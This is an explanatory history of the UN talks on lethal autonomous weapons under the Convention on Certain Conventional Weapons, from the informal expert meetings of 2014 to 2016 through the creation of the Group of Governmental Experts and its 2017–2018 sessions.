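# The creation of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons in 2016, and what followed

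## How did autonomous weapons come before the Convention, and what did the expert meetings of 2014 to 2016 do?

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the Group) is a diplomatic body that meets in Geneva to discuss weapons able to select and attack targets without further human action. The states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set it up in December 2016, after holding three years of informal talks that included soldiers, lawyers, roboticists and campaigners. Most of the Group's vocabulary and most of its disagreements date from those talks.

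### The Convention and its consensus rule

The Convention, often shortened to CCW, dates from 1980 and aims to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or that strike civilians and fighters alike. Its main text contains general and procedural rules, while the bans and restrictions are in five annexed protocols. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. States choose which protocols to join, so the parties can add a protocol on a new weapon without reopening the rest. The protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995, became a favourite precedent in the debate on autonomous weapons because the parties banned those lasers pre-emptively.

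In 2016 the Convention had 123 parties, formally called High Contracting Parties. They meet every year, and about every five years they hold a Review Conference, where they review the whole treaty and may open new work. They decide by consensus, so a single party can block a mandate by objecting. The Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* contrasts this with the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. The consensus rule gives states that build advanced weapons a reason to take part, because the other parties can't outvote them.

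### The route to Geneva

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which Wareham (2014) describes in *Report on Activities* as the first in-depth report on fully autonomous weapons by a non-profit organisation. The same month, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. In spring 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign, so her accounts of the Geneva meetings are partisan, but they record in detail what each delegation said. Many of the figures and national positions below come from them.

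Governments first debated autonomous weapons in the Human Rights Council, where Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on "lethal autonomous robotics" on 30 May 2013. Heyns wanted a moratorium, as the Arms Control Association notes. Twenty states replied, and several (Brazil, France, Pakistan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States) asked for the subject to go to the Convention.

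Because the Convention deals with weapons of war, choosing it as the forum moved the discussion towards the law of armed conflict and away from policing, where Heyns's concern with the right to life applies just as much. Ireland still raised the use of autonomous weapons in law enforcement at the first Geneva meeting, and in November 2014 Sierra Leone suggested a hybrid forum for disarmament and human rights, according to *Humanitarian arms control*, a chapter by Boulanin and Grip in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

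France's ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, who was due to chair the Convention's annual meeting in November 2013, then proposed a mandate there. The parties adopted it on 15 November by consensus, which any one state could have blocked. The chair would convene a four-day informal meeting of experts in May 2014 to discuss "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". He would then report "under his own responsibility", so the report would bind nobody. The mandate gave the meeting no power to negotiate or make recommendations. By Wareham's count, 44 states had spoken publicly on the subject by the end of 2013. No intergovernmental body had debated it before May 2013.

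### Fourteen days of talks

Simon-Michel chaired the first meeting, held from 13 to 16 May 2014, and 87 states took part, a record for a meeting of this kind. It opened with a general debate, followed by technical, ethical, legal and military sessions in which outside experts gave short talks and delegations responded, a format that set the pattern for the other two meetings. Much of the week was spent teaching delegates about the subject. Raja Chatila, a roboticist at France's national research centre, divided autonomy into gathering data, interpreting it, deciding and acting, and cautioned that machines would not soon understand complex situations in real time. Two other roboticists, Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey, debated whether anyone should build such weapons.

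Simon-Michel's report listed a pre-emptive ban as one possible way forward and recorded that many speakers saw "meaningful human control" as a helpful way to approach the problem of autonomy. The campaigning organisation Article 36 took up the latter passage in its *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* (2014). When the parties met that November to decide whether to continue, Russia voiced serious doubt about doing so, Boulanin and Grip report, but it did not block the decision.

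Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the second meeting, from 13 to 17 April 2015. The Campaign counted 90 states, while Morley (2015), in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes*, gives 88. Biontino had circulated a "food for thought" paper in advance, and the sessions went further into what makes a weapon autonomous and whether its use could be lawful. According to the Carnegie Council, Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, was among the experts who urged delegates to act soon because AI was developing rapidly. The UK and the US explained how their forces choose and approve targets. Drawing on interviews with delegations, Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the debate on LAWS at the CCW*, finds that states mostly kept to their positions of the year before, and that those that developed their positions sometimes widened the gap between the sides.

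For the third meeting, from 11 to 15 April 2016, the parties added one sentence to the mandate. It stated that the experts "may agree by consensus on recommendations for further work" for the Review Conference that December, according to the text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2016). Attendance rose again. Wareham (2016), in *Report on Activities*, counts 94 states, 82 of them parties to the Convention. Biontino, again in the chair, brought in 34 outside speakers and set aside a full day for the law of armed conflict. Ten states offered detailed definitions, more than ever before. On the last day, the meeting agreed to recommend that the Review Conference consider creating the Group.

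Two participants wrote in *The International Discussion Continues* (Just Security, 2016) that the main open issues were still the four that the lawyer Sarah Knuckey had identified after the first meeting: definitions, human control, accountability and weapons reviews.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most proposed definitions shared a core idea. Heyns described robotic weapons that, once activated, can choose and attack targets with no further human input. The US directive gives nearly the same definition. The definitions differed in how much a machine must be able to do before the term applies.

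The UK had the most demanding definition of autonomy. In a 2011 doctrine paper, the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems with a human level of understanding of their situation and called everything below that "automated". In April 2016 the British delegation described an autonomous system as one that could understand a commander's intent and decide for itself how to bring about the result. France based the distinction on predictability. In its view, an automated system follows set rules in a structured environment, while an autonomous one adapts to changing surroundings, so its operator cannot entirely foresee what it will do. Sweden doubted that anyone could draw such a line, because it saw automation and autonomy as lying on a continuum.

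The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, proposed looking at a machine's tasks rather than its sophistication. Few people worry about a weapon that navigates by itself. Using force, however, involves acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking a target, and Boulanin reports broad agreement by 2015 that the last two steps were the real concern. This "functional" approach covers any machine that performs those two steps without a human, even a crude one, but not a sophisticated machine that leaves them to a person.

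These differences determined which weapons a future rule could cover. France and Germany wanted a clear line between automated and autonomous weapons. One effect would be to keep existing weapons out of the discussion. The UK told the 2016 meeting that highly automated weapons already in service "should not be part of this discussion". India declined to offer a definition and called the proposed ones "self-serving", saying their sponsors wanted either to prohibit the weapons or to whitewash them. China had argued in 2014 that the talks would reach no meaningful conclusion without a clear definition, but in 2016 it also declined to offer one, as did Russia.

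Many campaigners thought it was too early to define the weapons. Richard Moyes of Article 36 argued in 2014 that doing so would narrow the talks to technical matters, and in 2016 the Norwegian lawyer Gro Nystuen pointed out that states usually settle the definition of a weapon at the end of treaty negotiations. This makes sense, because settling the definition first would decide much of a treaty's scope before anyone had agreed to have one. Even the word "lethal" was in dispute. The ICRC objected that whether a weapon kills depends on how people use it and on who is hit, and Switzerland preferred "use of force", which also covers attacks on property.

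The same disagreement explains why delegates could not settle whether the weapons already existed. At the 2016 meeting sixteen states, among them France, Israel, Russia, the UK and the US, said they did not. But some did exist under the ICRC's definition. Boulanin cites as examples Brimstone, a "fire-and-forget" missile that needs no guidance from its operator after launch, and Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. He adds that such systems had caused little alarm because armed forces mostly used them for defence, against objects, or in simple and predictable settings. The US position looks awkward because its own directive counts as autonomous any weapon that can select and engage targets without further human input, even where a supervisor can override it, a description that seems to fit systems already in service. Boulanin notes that neither the US nor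 the UK presented its national definition at the 2014 meeting.

Delegations drew opposite conclusions from the claim that autonomous weapons did not yet exist. The UK said it was "too soon to ban something we cannot define". Egypt asked why it was difficult to ban weapons that everyone agreed did not exist, and why some states had policies to regulate them if they had none.

### Accountability and national reviews

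If an autonomous weapon unlawfully kills civilians, blame might fall on the programmer, the manufacturer, the commander who ordered the mission or the operator who watched over it, among others. France and Germany feared that all of them might escape individual criminal responsibility. Sweden and Ireland answered that states remain responsible for the weapons they use, however many people and machines share in the decision. That is correct, but it doesn't resolve the French and German concern, because a state can owe reparation for an unlawful attack even if no court can convict anyone for it. At the 2016 meeting, the UK held that responsibility rests with the human operator and runs up the chain of command. Ten states at that meeting stressed the need for a clear framework, but according to Just Security most spoke of "accountability" without defining it.

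Participants split differently over national reviews of new weapons. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. (The organisation Article 36 takes its name from this clause.) Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, the US and others saw such reviews as the way to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with the law. Review boards can already attach conditions to how a weapon is made or used.

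China and India disagreed. Each state reviews its own weapons, with no international oversight and little openness about its criteria, and two states could apply the same rule differently. In 2016 India asked the states that conduct reviews how many times they had rejected a weapon, which was a good question because a procedure that has never rejected one is weak evidence of restraint. Boulanin found that most countries would have to build a procedure from scratch, and Switzerland warned that testing a machine that picks its own targets could take extensive experiments. In a briefing paper for the third meeting, Article 36 (2016) noted that only six states had given even a short outline of their review procedures in the talks. The ICRC supported reviews but told the 2015 meeting that they were no substitute for considering international options, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015)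 reported.

### What states wanted done

Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban at the first meeting. By the end of the third, the Campaign listed fourteen supporters: those five and Algeria, Bolivia, Chile, Costa Rica, Ghana, Mexico, Nicaragua, the State of Palestine and Zimbabwe. They argued that machines would never be able to tell civilians from fighters, or weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, as the law requires. They also argued that it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill a person, however well the machine performs. Better technology could in principle defeat the first argument but not the second, which is perhaps why supporters of a ban relied on both. None of the major military powers was on the list, and under the consensus rule a ban needed their agreement.

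In 2014 Austria proposed, as a compromise, that states freeze the development and testing of autonomous weapons. Spain replied that a moratorium was premature until states had agreed on its scope, and France said it would hamper civilian research on the same technology.

Other states considered existing law sufficient, among them Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey in 2016. The UK saw no need for a ban as long as states made sure a weapon could be used lawfully before they approved it. On this view, the law of armed conflict applies to every weapon, including new ones, so an army may not use a machine in conditions where the machine cannot distinguish civilians. Critics doubted that rules written for people could be applied so easily to machines. Norway observed that many of the core rules presume human judgment in the decision, and Brazil questioned whether the First Additional Protocol,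 which seemed to address human actions, was relevant to machines. The camps overlapped. The Netherlands, for example, opposed deploying weapons without meaningful human control, but it would not support a moratorium either, and promised to review its policy in five years.

The United States and Israel went further and argued that autonomy could reduce civilian harm, with the US pointing to greater precision and Israel to possible humanitarian advantages. Arkin had given the fullest version of this argument in 2014, arguing that robots feel no fear or anger, take no revenge, and might in time behave better in combat than soldiers do. But he thought no state should deploy them unless they could comply with the law, and he supported a moratorium in the meantime. In the report on its own expert meeting, the ICRC recorded the reply that such weapons would more likely have a limited ability to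 comply with the law, and that remotely operated weapons under direct human control could deliver many of the same benefits. Neither side had much evidence, since most delegations said that nobody had built such weapons yet.

Switzerland offered a way to go on without settling any of this. Its "compliance-based approach" began with a wide working definition that covered weapons carrying out tasks governed by the law of armed conflict "in partial or full replacement of a human in the use of force". States would then work out what the law requires when a machine performs those tasks. The Swiss argued that it was too early to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable systems. New Zealand and Canada welcomed the approach, and even Russia called the definition "interesting" and worth discussing. The approach must have appealed partly because no state had to concede anything yet, though for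 supporters of a ban that was also its weakness.

### From "control" to "involvement"

Participants came closest to agreeing that people must keep some control over the use of force. Article 36 had coined the phrase "meaningful human control" and promoted it in briefing papers for the meetings of November 2013 and May 2014. The phrase spread quickly, and eighteen delegations used it at the 2015 meeting. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, found that the idea appealed intuitively to many of those involved, even without a precise definition.

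Others distrusted "meaningful human control" because it lacked a precise definition. India warned against a rush to judgement, and France asked how anyone would put the concept into practice. The US objected that "meaningful" invites subjective readings and that "control" may not suit situations in which no human can intervene directly. It preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of its own directive. Article 36 (2016) replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states spelled out what they required, and that the adjective served mainly to show that they still had to do so.

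Article 36 was surely right about the adjective. The nouns, "control" and "judgment", differ more. The Campaign wanted human control over target selection and every individual attack. The US applied "judgment" to the full range of activities in developing and using a weapon, which would include designing it and deciding to send it out. A weapon that chose its own targets hours after launch might therefore fail the Campaign's standard but meet the American one, if competent people had tested it and judged the mission suitable.

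Biontino circulated draft recommendations on the second day of the April 2016 meeting and took them into informal consultations on the third. The agreed text referred to "appropriate human involvement with regard to lethal force". It took "appropriate" from the American phrase but replaced the contested words "control" and "judgment" with the weaker "involvement", since a person can be involved in an attack without controlling it or exercising much judgment over it. Biontino called the result a "rapprochement", while Wareham found the phrase awkward. The text did not require such involvement. It described states' views on the matter as of "critical importance" and left the Group, if the Review Conference created one, to find out what those views had in common.

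## What did states decide in December 2016, and what did people expect?

The recommendation that experts agreed in April 2016 (CCW/CONF.V/2) committed states to little. In the wording that Wareham reproduces, states "may decide to establish" an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts. According to Just Security, the Group would then "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options" related to the new technology. The Group could only make recommendations, and only if its members agreed. The parties would then have to decide by consensus whether to act.

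The Group had a long list of tasks, which included identifying the characteristics of autonomous weapons, drawing up a working definition and considering how international law applies to them. *Humanitarian arms control regimes*, SIPRI's account of the year by Davis, Boulanin and colleagues, lists the other topics: human rights law where applicable, legal and political responsibility, ethics, regional and global stability, the threshold for going to war, arms races, the spread of the weapons to armed groups and others, and risks from cyber operations. The informal meetings had already covered roughly all of these. Just Security remarked at the time that a broad agenda is useful for learning about a subject, but that regulation needs a narrow one.

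Even this took Biontino three rounds of consultations and four drafts. Davis and colleagues report that China and Russia had the strongest doubts about whether an expert group was the right format. China said it was dissatisfied with the final text but could live with it. Russia called the recommendations "informal" and more formal talks "premature", since states still disagreed about what they were discussing. In the closing session, a Russian representative warned that Russia might withdraw from the consensus if the Group became more than a venue for discussion. The Convention's rules allowed Russia to do this alone, so supporters of a treaty had warning of the difficulty eight months before the Group existed.

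Campaigners disliked the text for the opposite reason. Ray Acheson (2016), in *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons*, an editorial for the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, called the mandate unambitious given the pace of the technology. The recommendation did leave supporters of a ban free to go elsewhere, because it said the Convention should continue its work "while not prejudging discussions in other fora". It also left open how long the Group would meet, though Wareham noted wide support in April for about six weeks spread over 2017 and 2018.

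### From the preparatory meeting to Decision 1

The parties met from 31 August to 2 September 2016 to prepare the Review Conference. *From killer robots to incendiary weapons* (Roele, 2016) lists thirty explicit endorsements of a Group, from 27 states, the European Union, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch. China was now one of those states. India preferred the vaguer "continued consideration" of the subject. The United States considered a formal group premature and suggested more informal meetings first. Russia took a similar line, pointing out that the weapons had no standard definition and were not in operation. It later noted that the April text was a recommendation, not a requirement. Pakistan, with China's support, asked for the chair to rotate between regions after three meetings under French and German chairs.

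By December the US no longer objected. In *Moving forward in 2016*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots lists the US, France and the UK as supporters of a Group, and Russia as the only country that explicitly refused. Wareham had travelled to Moscow at the end of September to argue for a Group, apparently without much effect. At the Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 12 December under Ambassador Tehmina Janjua of Pakistan, Russia repeated that creating one was premature. According to Just Security's *CCW Review Conference* (2016), the outcome was in doubt until the afternoon of the last day.

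On Friday 16 December, the Conference adopted its final declaration, published in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). Decision 1 of the declaration set up an open-ended Group on the same subject as the informal meetings, to work within the objectives and purposes of the Convention. The Group was to meet for ten days in 2017, follow the April recommendations and report to the parties' annual meeting that year. Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India would chair it. The first session would run from 24 to 28 April if the financial conditions were met by 1 March, and otherwise from 21 to 25 August. The second would run from 13 to 17 November.

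The timetable left five days between the end of the second session and the start of the annual meeting that would receive the report. Funding was a more basic problem, because some states had not paid their contributions and new UN accounting rules required funds to be available 90 days before a meeting. Just Security puts the estimated cost of both weeks at about $277,000, a small sum for governments, but the Group still lost a session in 2017 because of the shortage. The decision also gave the Group only two weeks in one year instead of six weeks over two years, and the parties would need another consensus to continue in 2018.

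Accounts of Russia's part differ. Just Security writes that the parties reached consensus only because Russia "abstained", while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots writes that Russia "relented". Human Rights Watch (2016) reports only that the countries agreed by consensus. The United Nations record's paragraph on the adoption mentions no vote or abstention, only that the Conference adopted the declaration "as orally amended". There was apparently no vote to abstain from, so "abstained" probably means that Russia did not object. "Relented" is fair if it means the same thing, but nothing suggests that Russia had changed its mind about the Group. It had reasons to let the decision through, since the mandate was limited to discussion, as Russia had demanded in April, and would need renewal within a year.

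The Group was still a sizeable result by the standards of that week, when three other contested subjects failed to receive a new expert group. Incendiary weapons and anti-vehicle mines each got an item on the agenda of the next annual meeting. Roele reports that Russia had already refused to accept an expert group on the mines. The parties agreed only to consultations about a possible agenda item on explosive weapons in populated areas. According to Davis and colleagues, they first removed both "explosive weapons" and "populated areas" from the text.

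### What formal status changed

"Open-ended" refers to the Group's membership, not its duration. SIPRI explains that all parties to the Convention may take part and other states may attend as observers. This was hardly new, since eleven states that had never signed the Convention attended the informal meeting of April 2016. Translation did more to widen participation. Wareham expected the UN to translate a formal group's key documents into its official languages, as China and others had asked, which would help developing countries with small delegations.

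Governments would also have more time to respond to one another, which is mainly what a Group of Governmental Experts is for. Presentations by outside experts had filled much of the informal sessions, and the new group would meet for twice as long each year.

The largest change was that the Group would report as a body. The chairs of the informal meetings had written their reports on their own responsibility, and the Review Conference only took note of them. In November 2017 the parties specified that the Group would work and adopt its report by consensus. A consensus report carries more weight because no participating party has objected to it, but it may also contain less. The French chair could list a pre-emptive ban as a possible way forward in 2014 without anyone's permission, whereas the Group could do so only if opponents of a ban did not object.

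The Group's formal status did not give it authority to negotiate. Just Security points out that the parties could have included negotiation of a ban or regulation in the mandate but did not. Campaigners valued the political pressure that a formal body might create. On the opening day of the Conference, Human Rights Watch (2016) called a Group the "only credible outcome", arguing that it would create an expectation of concrete results. States could still fail to meet that expectation, but failure would be somewhat more embarrassing in a formal body with a published report.

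### Hopes and forecasts

In *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* (2016), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the decision as a step towards prohibition, but called the two weeks of meetings the "bare minimum required to demonstrate credible progress". Human Rights Watch was warmer, calling the Group a major step toward negotiations for a ban. Its arms director, Steve Goose, wanted immediate action because "once these weapons exist, there will be no stopping them". Acheson (2016) was the least impressed, complaining in *Need more than “slow but steady” when lives are at stake* that the parties had taken "the most minimal steps possible" on every issue before them. That seems a little harsh on the decision about autonomous weapons, since the other subjects received much less.

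Supporters of the Group wanted different things from it, and its mandate was vague enough to allow for them. In *States to start formal talks on killer robots in 2017* (2016), Article 36 asked the Group to work out what meaningful human control consists of and then prohibit any system that falls outside those limits. It still opposed starting with a technical definition, this time because new technology could soon make one irrelevant. It argued that a standard of human control would last longer and let states with little technical knowledge take part on equal terms. The European Union's statement of 13 December, *Fifth Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2016), put a working definition first, followed by the application of existing law. The EU thought this might lead to best practices and policy guidelines, including for national weapons reviews. It wanted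 the Group to focus on emerging rather than existing weapons and to leave out civilian robotics. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, France, the UK and the US had similarly limited aims.

The biggest surprise of the week was China's first position paper on the subject, prepared for the Review Conference. In April China had mostly reacted to other delegations. The paper found uncertainties in how well existing law could deal with autonomous weapons and supported a legally binding instrument, citing the protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent. No other permanent member of the UN Security Council had taken that position. Campaigners were pleased, but there were reasons for caution. As Davis and colleagues summarised it, the proposed instrument concerned the use of the weapons, so it might not cover developing or making them. China had also declined in April to define the weapons,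 and a binding rule with a narrow enough definition would restrict very little. China did not join the list of states calling for a ban.

That list grew to nineteen at the Conference when Argentina, Guatemala, Panama, Peru and Venezuela joined. Only sixteen of the nineteen were parties to the Convention. Egypt had signed but not ratified it, and Ghana and Zimbabwe attended as observers. The sixteen made up 13 per cent of the official total of 123 parties (121 in Just Security). Twelve were Latin American states, and the other four were Algeria, the Holy See, Pakistan and the State of Palestine. The list had more than doubled from nine at the start of the year, which was quick growth for a campaign less than four years old. However, several states whose consent a ban needed had already rejected one.

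India told the Conference that autonomous weapons would be a "test case" of whether the Convention could respond meaningfully to new technology. Just Security, which reports the remark, expected modest results. It saw consensus only on the need to keep talking, and predicted that, barring a catastrophe involving an autonomous system, the Group would probably get more meetings in 2018 but no mandate to negotiate. It warned that readers hoping for regulation would "likely be disappointed".

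Part of its explanation was that campaigners had framed the problem badly. By speaking of "fully autonomous" weapons, they evoked a frightening future and avoided the awkward fact that some thirty countries had made or used weapons since 1980 that could select and engage targets by themselves. Governments that owned such weapons could then reasonably ask how future ones would differ. On this view, campaigners might do better to seek rules on a smaller class, such as offensive systems or those designed mainly to attack people.

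In April, Acheson had made much the same complaint about the other side, saying that Israel, Japan, Russia and the UK described autonomous weapons as so distant that no rule would ever affect their own projects, even though Israel already had the Harpy drone and Britain the experimental Taranis aircraft. Both complaints have some truth. Treating the weapons as distant meant that campaigners did not have to say which existing missiles they would prohibit, and governments did not have to defend those missiles. This suited both sides while they were only exploring the subject, but a Group that was supposed to produce a working definition would have to address whether it covered existing missiles.

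### What earlier expert groups had achieved

Several campaigners were encouraged by the record of earlier expert groups. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots observed that past Groups of Governmental Experts "have led to negotiations of new CCW protocols", and Article 36 and Acheson made the same argument. The statement is accurate, but whether it gave much reason to expect a treaty on autonomous weapons depends on those groups' mandates and which weapons they dealt with.

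An expert group discussed blinding lasers in 1994 and 1995 while preparing the first Review Conference, which was mainly about landmines, and the parties adopted the protocol in October 1995. The ban seems to have held, since in 2016 the parties welcomed the fact that there had been "no confirmed use" of such weapons. But a laser designed to blind people permanently is a specific device with a specific effect, so states could prohibit it without giving up lasers for range-finding or guidance. Autonomy, by contrast, is a capability that engineers can add to missiles, drones, ships and guns, and armed forces wanted it for many purposes. Human Rights Watch (2016) had told the preparatory meeting that it was confronting a possible change in the nature of warfare as well as seeking to regulate or ban a specific weapon. It still hoped for a sixth protocol, but if it was right about the stakes,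 the laser precedent was weaker than campaigners suggested.

The protocol on explosive remnants of war, meaning unexploded and abandoned munitions, is a closer match in procedure. The parties adopted it in November 2003, and it entered into force in November 2006. Just Security gives 2006 as the year of adoption, probably confusing it with entry into force, which comes six months after twenty states have consented to be bound. The same article stresses that the expert group behind this protocol had authority to negotiate, unlike the one on autonomous weapons. That difference is important, but in December 2001 the parties had asked the group only to discuss the problem, and they gave it a mandate to negotiate a year later. A discussion group could therefore quickly become a negotiating one. It helped that the protocol deals mainly with clearing up after a conflict and bans no weapon, which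 made it much easier for the major military powers to accept.

Hopeful accounts of this history leave out cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. The bombs that fail to explode go on killing civilians for years. In November 2007 the parties instructed an expert group to negotiate a proposal on these weapons, a stronger mandate than the one of December 2016. The group worked for four years, and its draft protocol would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 but permitted many newer ones. The draft failed to win consensus at the Fourth Review Conference in November 2011. Much of the opposition came from states that wanted stricter rules and feared that a weak protocol would legitimise weapons many of them had already renounced.

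An expert group was therefore a normal step towards a protocol, but it did not guarantee one. Even permission to negotiate had not been enough to produce a protocol when the parties disagreed about giving up a weapon that some of them valued. In this respect, autonomous weapons were more like cluster munitions than blinding lasers, and their Group began without permission to negotiate.

### The route outside the Convention

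Governments negotiated the major bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the Convention, after it had failed to prohibit either weapon. In 1996 the first Review Conference tightened the protocol on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. Canada then began the Ottawa Process, a separate negotiation among states willing to accept a ban, which produced the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997. After the Third Review Conference failed to agree on effective action against cluster munitions in 2006, Norway began a similar negotiation, the Oslo Process. It led to the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008, three years before the older Convention's own talks in Geneva collapsed. Wareham calls the older Convention a useful "incubator" in both cases, because governments had become familiar with the problem at its meetings and some had learned there that consensus would not solve it.

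The method works because states that reject the aim can stay away but can't veto the text. The resulting rules may be far stricter. The cluster-munitions treaty bans the weapon unconditionally and gives its members eight years to destroy their stockpiles. By the end of 2016 it had 100 parties, according to Davis and colleagues. But the United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither treaty. Such a treaty may still discredit a weapon among states that don't join, but for autonomous weapons those states would probably include the countries most able to build them.

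Campaigners kept open the option of negotiating outside the Convention from the start. Mexico told the April meeting that negotiations need not take place within it. The Campaign supported an expert group "but not at any cost", because it feared a long process with a weak result or none. Just Security raised the question of when supporters of a ban would lose patience, and suggested that the world might one day have a Mexico City or Rio convention on autonomous weapons because so many of those supporters were in Latin America.

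## What did the Group achieve in its first three years?

The Group's first session was planned for April 2017 but was moved to the fallback dates in August, apparently because money was short. On 30 May, Matthew Rowland, the British ambassador due to chair that year's annual meeting, cancelled the August week because of unpaid bills.

### Paying for the meetings

The parties pay for the Convention's meetings themselves, using a method set out in the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) on that November's annual meeting. Each party owes a share of the cost of the venue, translation, interpretation and secretariat, based on the scale the UN uses to divide its own budget among its members. States outside the Convention receive a bill afterwards for any meeting they attend.

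Several countries had fallen behind on their dues. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic Efforts Falter*, Brazil owed 86 per cent of the total arrears across four disarmament treaties, including the Convention, and had last paid its Convention dues in 2010. Wareham writes that Brazil also owed the vast majority of the Convention's own arrears. In *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, SIPRI's account of the year, Davis and Verbruggen blame the shortage on both unpaid dues and a UN financial system that required all the money for a meeting in advance.

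The November session was also uncertain. In a letter of 6 June, cited in *Money Woes Curtail ‘Killer Robot’ Talks* (Schmitt, 2017), Rowland said it would take place if there were sufficient funds. Brazil, whose arrears had delayed the discussions, paid later in the year, which Wareham says made the session possible. At the session, Brazil called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

In November the parties adopted measures to avoid a repeat. If money is short 90 days before a meeting, the chair may now propose shortening it, making some of it informal or cutting interpretation, instead of cancelling it. These measures made it easier to hold meetings despite arrears, but did little to collect the unpaid dues. A party that owes two full years' dues and cannot pay is only "encouraged" to ask the UN's finance office for help.

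In August, 116 founders and other experts from robotics and AI companies (126 by the Campaign's count) responded to the cancellation with an open letter urging governments to renew their efforts. The letter brought publicity to the stalled process but could not restore the lost week. By the time the Group met, 19 months had passed since the last informal meeting.

### The session of November 2017

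The Group met from 13 to 17 November. Wareham counts 86 countries at the meeting. *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems* (Teicher, 2017), an account by an adviser to the ICT4Peace Foundation who followed the talks, gives the same number. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' review of the year, *2017* (2017), gives 91. By either count, attendance was about as high as at the informal meetings.

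Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian ambassador who chaired the Group, tried to keep it out of the argument over definitions. Davis and Verbruggen write that he wanted delegations to understand the underlying issues better first. He circulated a three-page paper of broad questions, and governments submitted nine working papers, including the first from Russia and the United States. He also favoured action by national governments and industry alongside international rules. Human Rights Watch (2017) endorsed this approach as a route to a ban, which Gill had not set as an aim for the Group.

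Outside experts still took up much of the week. On the technology panel, they differed over how fast AI would advance but agreed that a ban was unlikely to interfere with AI's peaceful uses, a concern France had raised in 2014. Two of them thought inspectors could verify a ban with industry's cooperation, much as they verify the ban on chemical weapons. Acheson (2017), in *Confronting reality*, concluded from the panel that engineers were nearly able to build autonomous weapons but could not program them with the judgment needed to follow the law.

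The military panel the next morning was more divided. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme Acheson writes for, reported that Alan Brown, a British lieutenant colonel, said a robot in urban fighting would struggle to open a door, let alone tell a child from a combatant. Brown nevertheless rejected the fear that nobody would be accountable for a machine's mistakes, saying the commander would be responsible under existing law. Egypt and Sierra Leone questioned another panellist's claim that autonomous weapons would cause less harm to civilians. Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland objected to attempts to limit the discussion to future technology. Experts and states widely agreed that people must keep some control over selecting and attacking targets, but not on what that control consists of.

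On the legal and ethical panel, an expert presenting the work of a UNESCO commission argued that people cannot delegate the moral responsibility for taking a life to a machine, because that would violate human dignity. All states accepted that the law of armed conflict applied to autonomous weapons. Davis and Verbruggen report that states disagreed over whether human rights law also applied, while Teicher describes them as agreeing that both did. Most states saw national weapons reviews as useful, but states did not agree that the reviews were enough.

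Delegates returned to the question of definitions despite Gill's efforts to avoid it. The Netherlands proposed to count only weapons that pick targets matching set criteria and that nobody can stop once an attack has begun. This definition is narrower than the one in the American directive, which includes weapons that a supervisor can override. According to Teicher, some delegations had come to see the demand for a definition as a way of stalling. The film "Slaughterbots", in which swarms of tiny drones hunt people by facial recognition, appeared on the eve of the session and shaped the debate in the press, but Teicher reports that delegates went on discussing what an autonomous weapon was.

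States disagreed more about what to do next. France and Germany proposed a non-binding political declaration, followed by a code of conduct. Venezuela, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement of more than 100 states, called for negotiations on binding rules. Wareham infers that most states now wanted new law, but this reads a lot into a group statement, since India belongs to the Movement and a year earlier had asked only for "continued consideration". Brazil, Iraq and Uganda brought the number of states calling for a ban to 22.

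Russia and the US thought even a political declaration was premature. Wareham also lists China among the states opposed to any action at this stage, although China's 2016 paper had supported a binding instrument. The Group worked by consensus, so these objections were decisive.

The report the Group adopted on the Friday evening therefore contained few commitments. Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting* lists its main conclusions: the law of armed conflict applies fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones; states remain responsible for deploying new weapons in war; and the Group's work should not hamper civilian research. The Group also decided to discuss the characteristics of the weapons, the interaction between people and machines, and the policy options in 2018. Most states told Gill that the draft lacked ambition.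 He replied that, speaking as a national representative, he shared their disappointment.

### What the Group could agree on in 2018 and 2019

The parties gave the Group ten days in 2018 and kept Gill as chair. It met from 9 to 13 April and from 27 to 31 August. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists 90 participating states, 84 of them parties to the Convention. Reaching Critical Will (2017) had relayed the Campaign's request for more discussion between governments and fewer expert panels. Gill largely ran the 2018 sessions that way, keeping panels only for the military uses of the technology.

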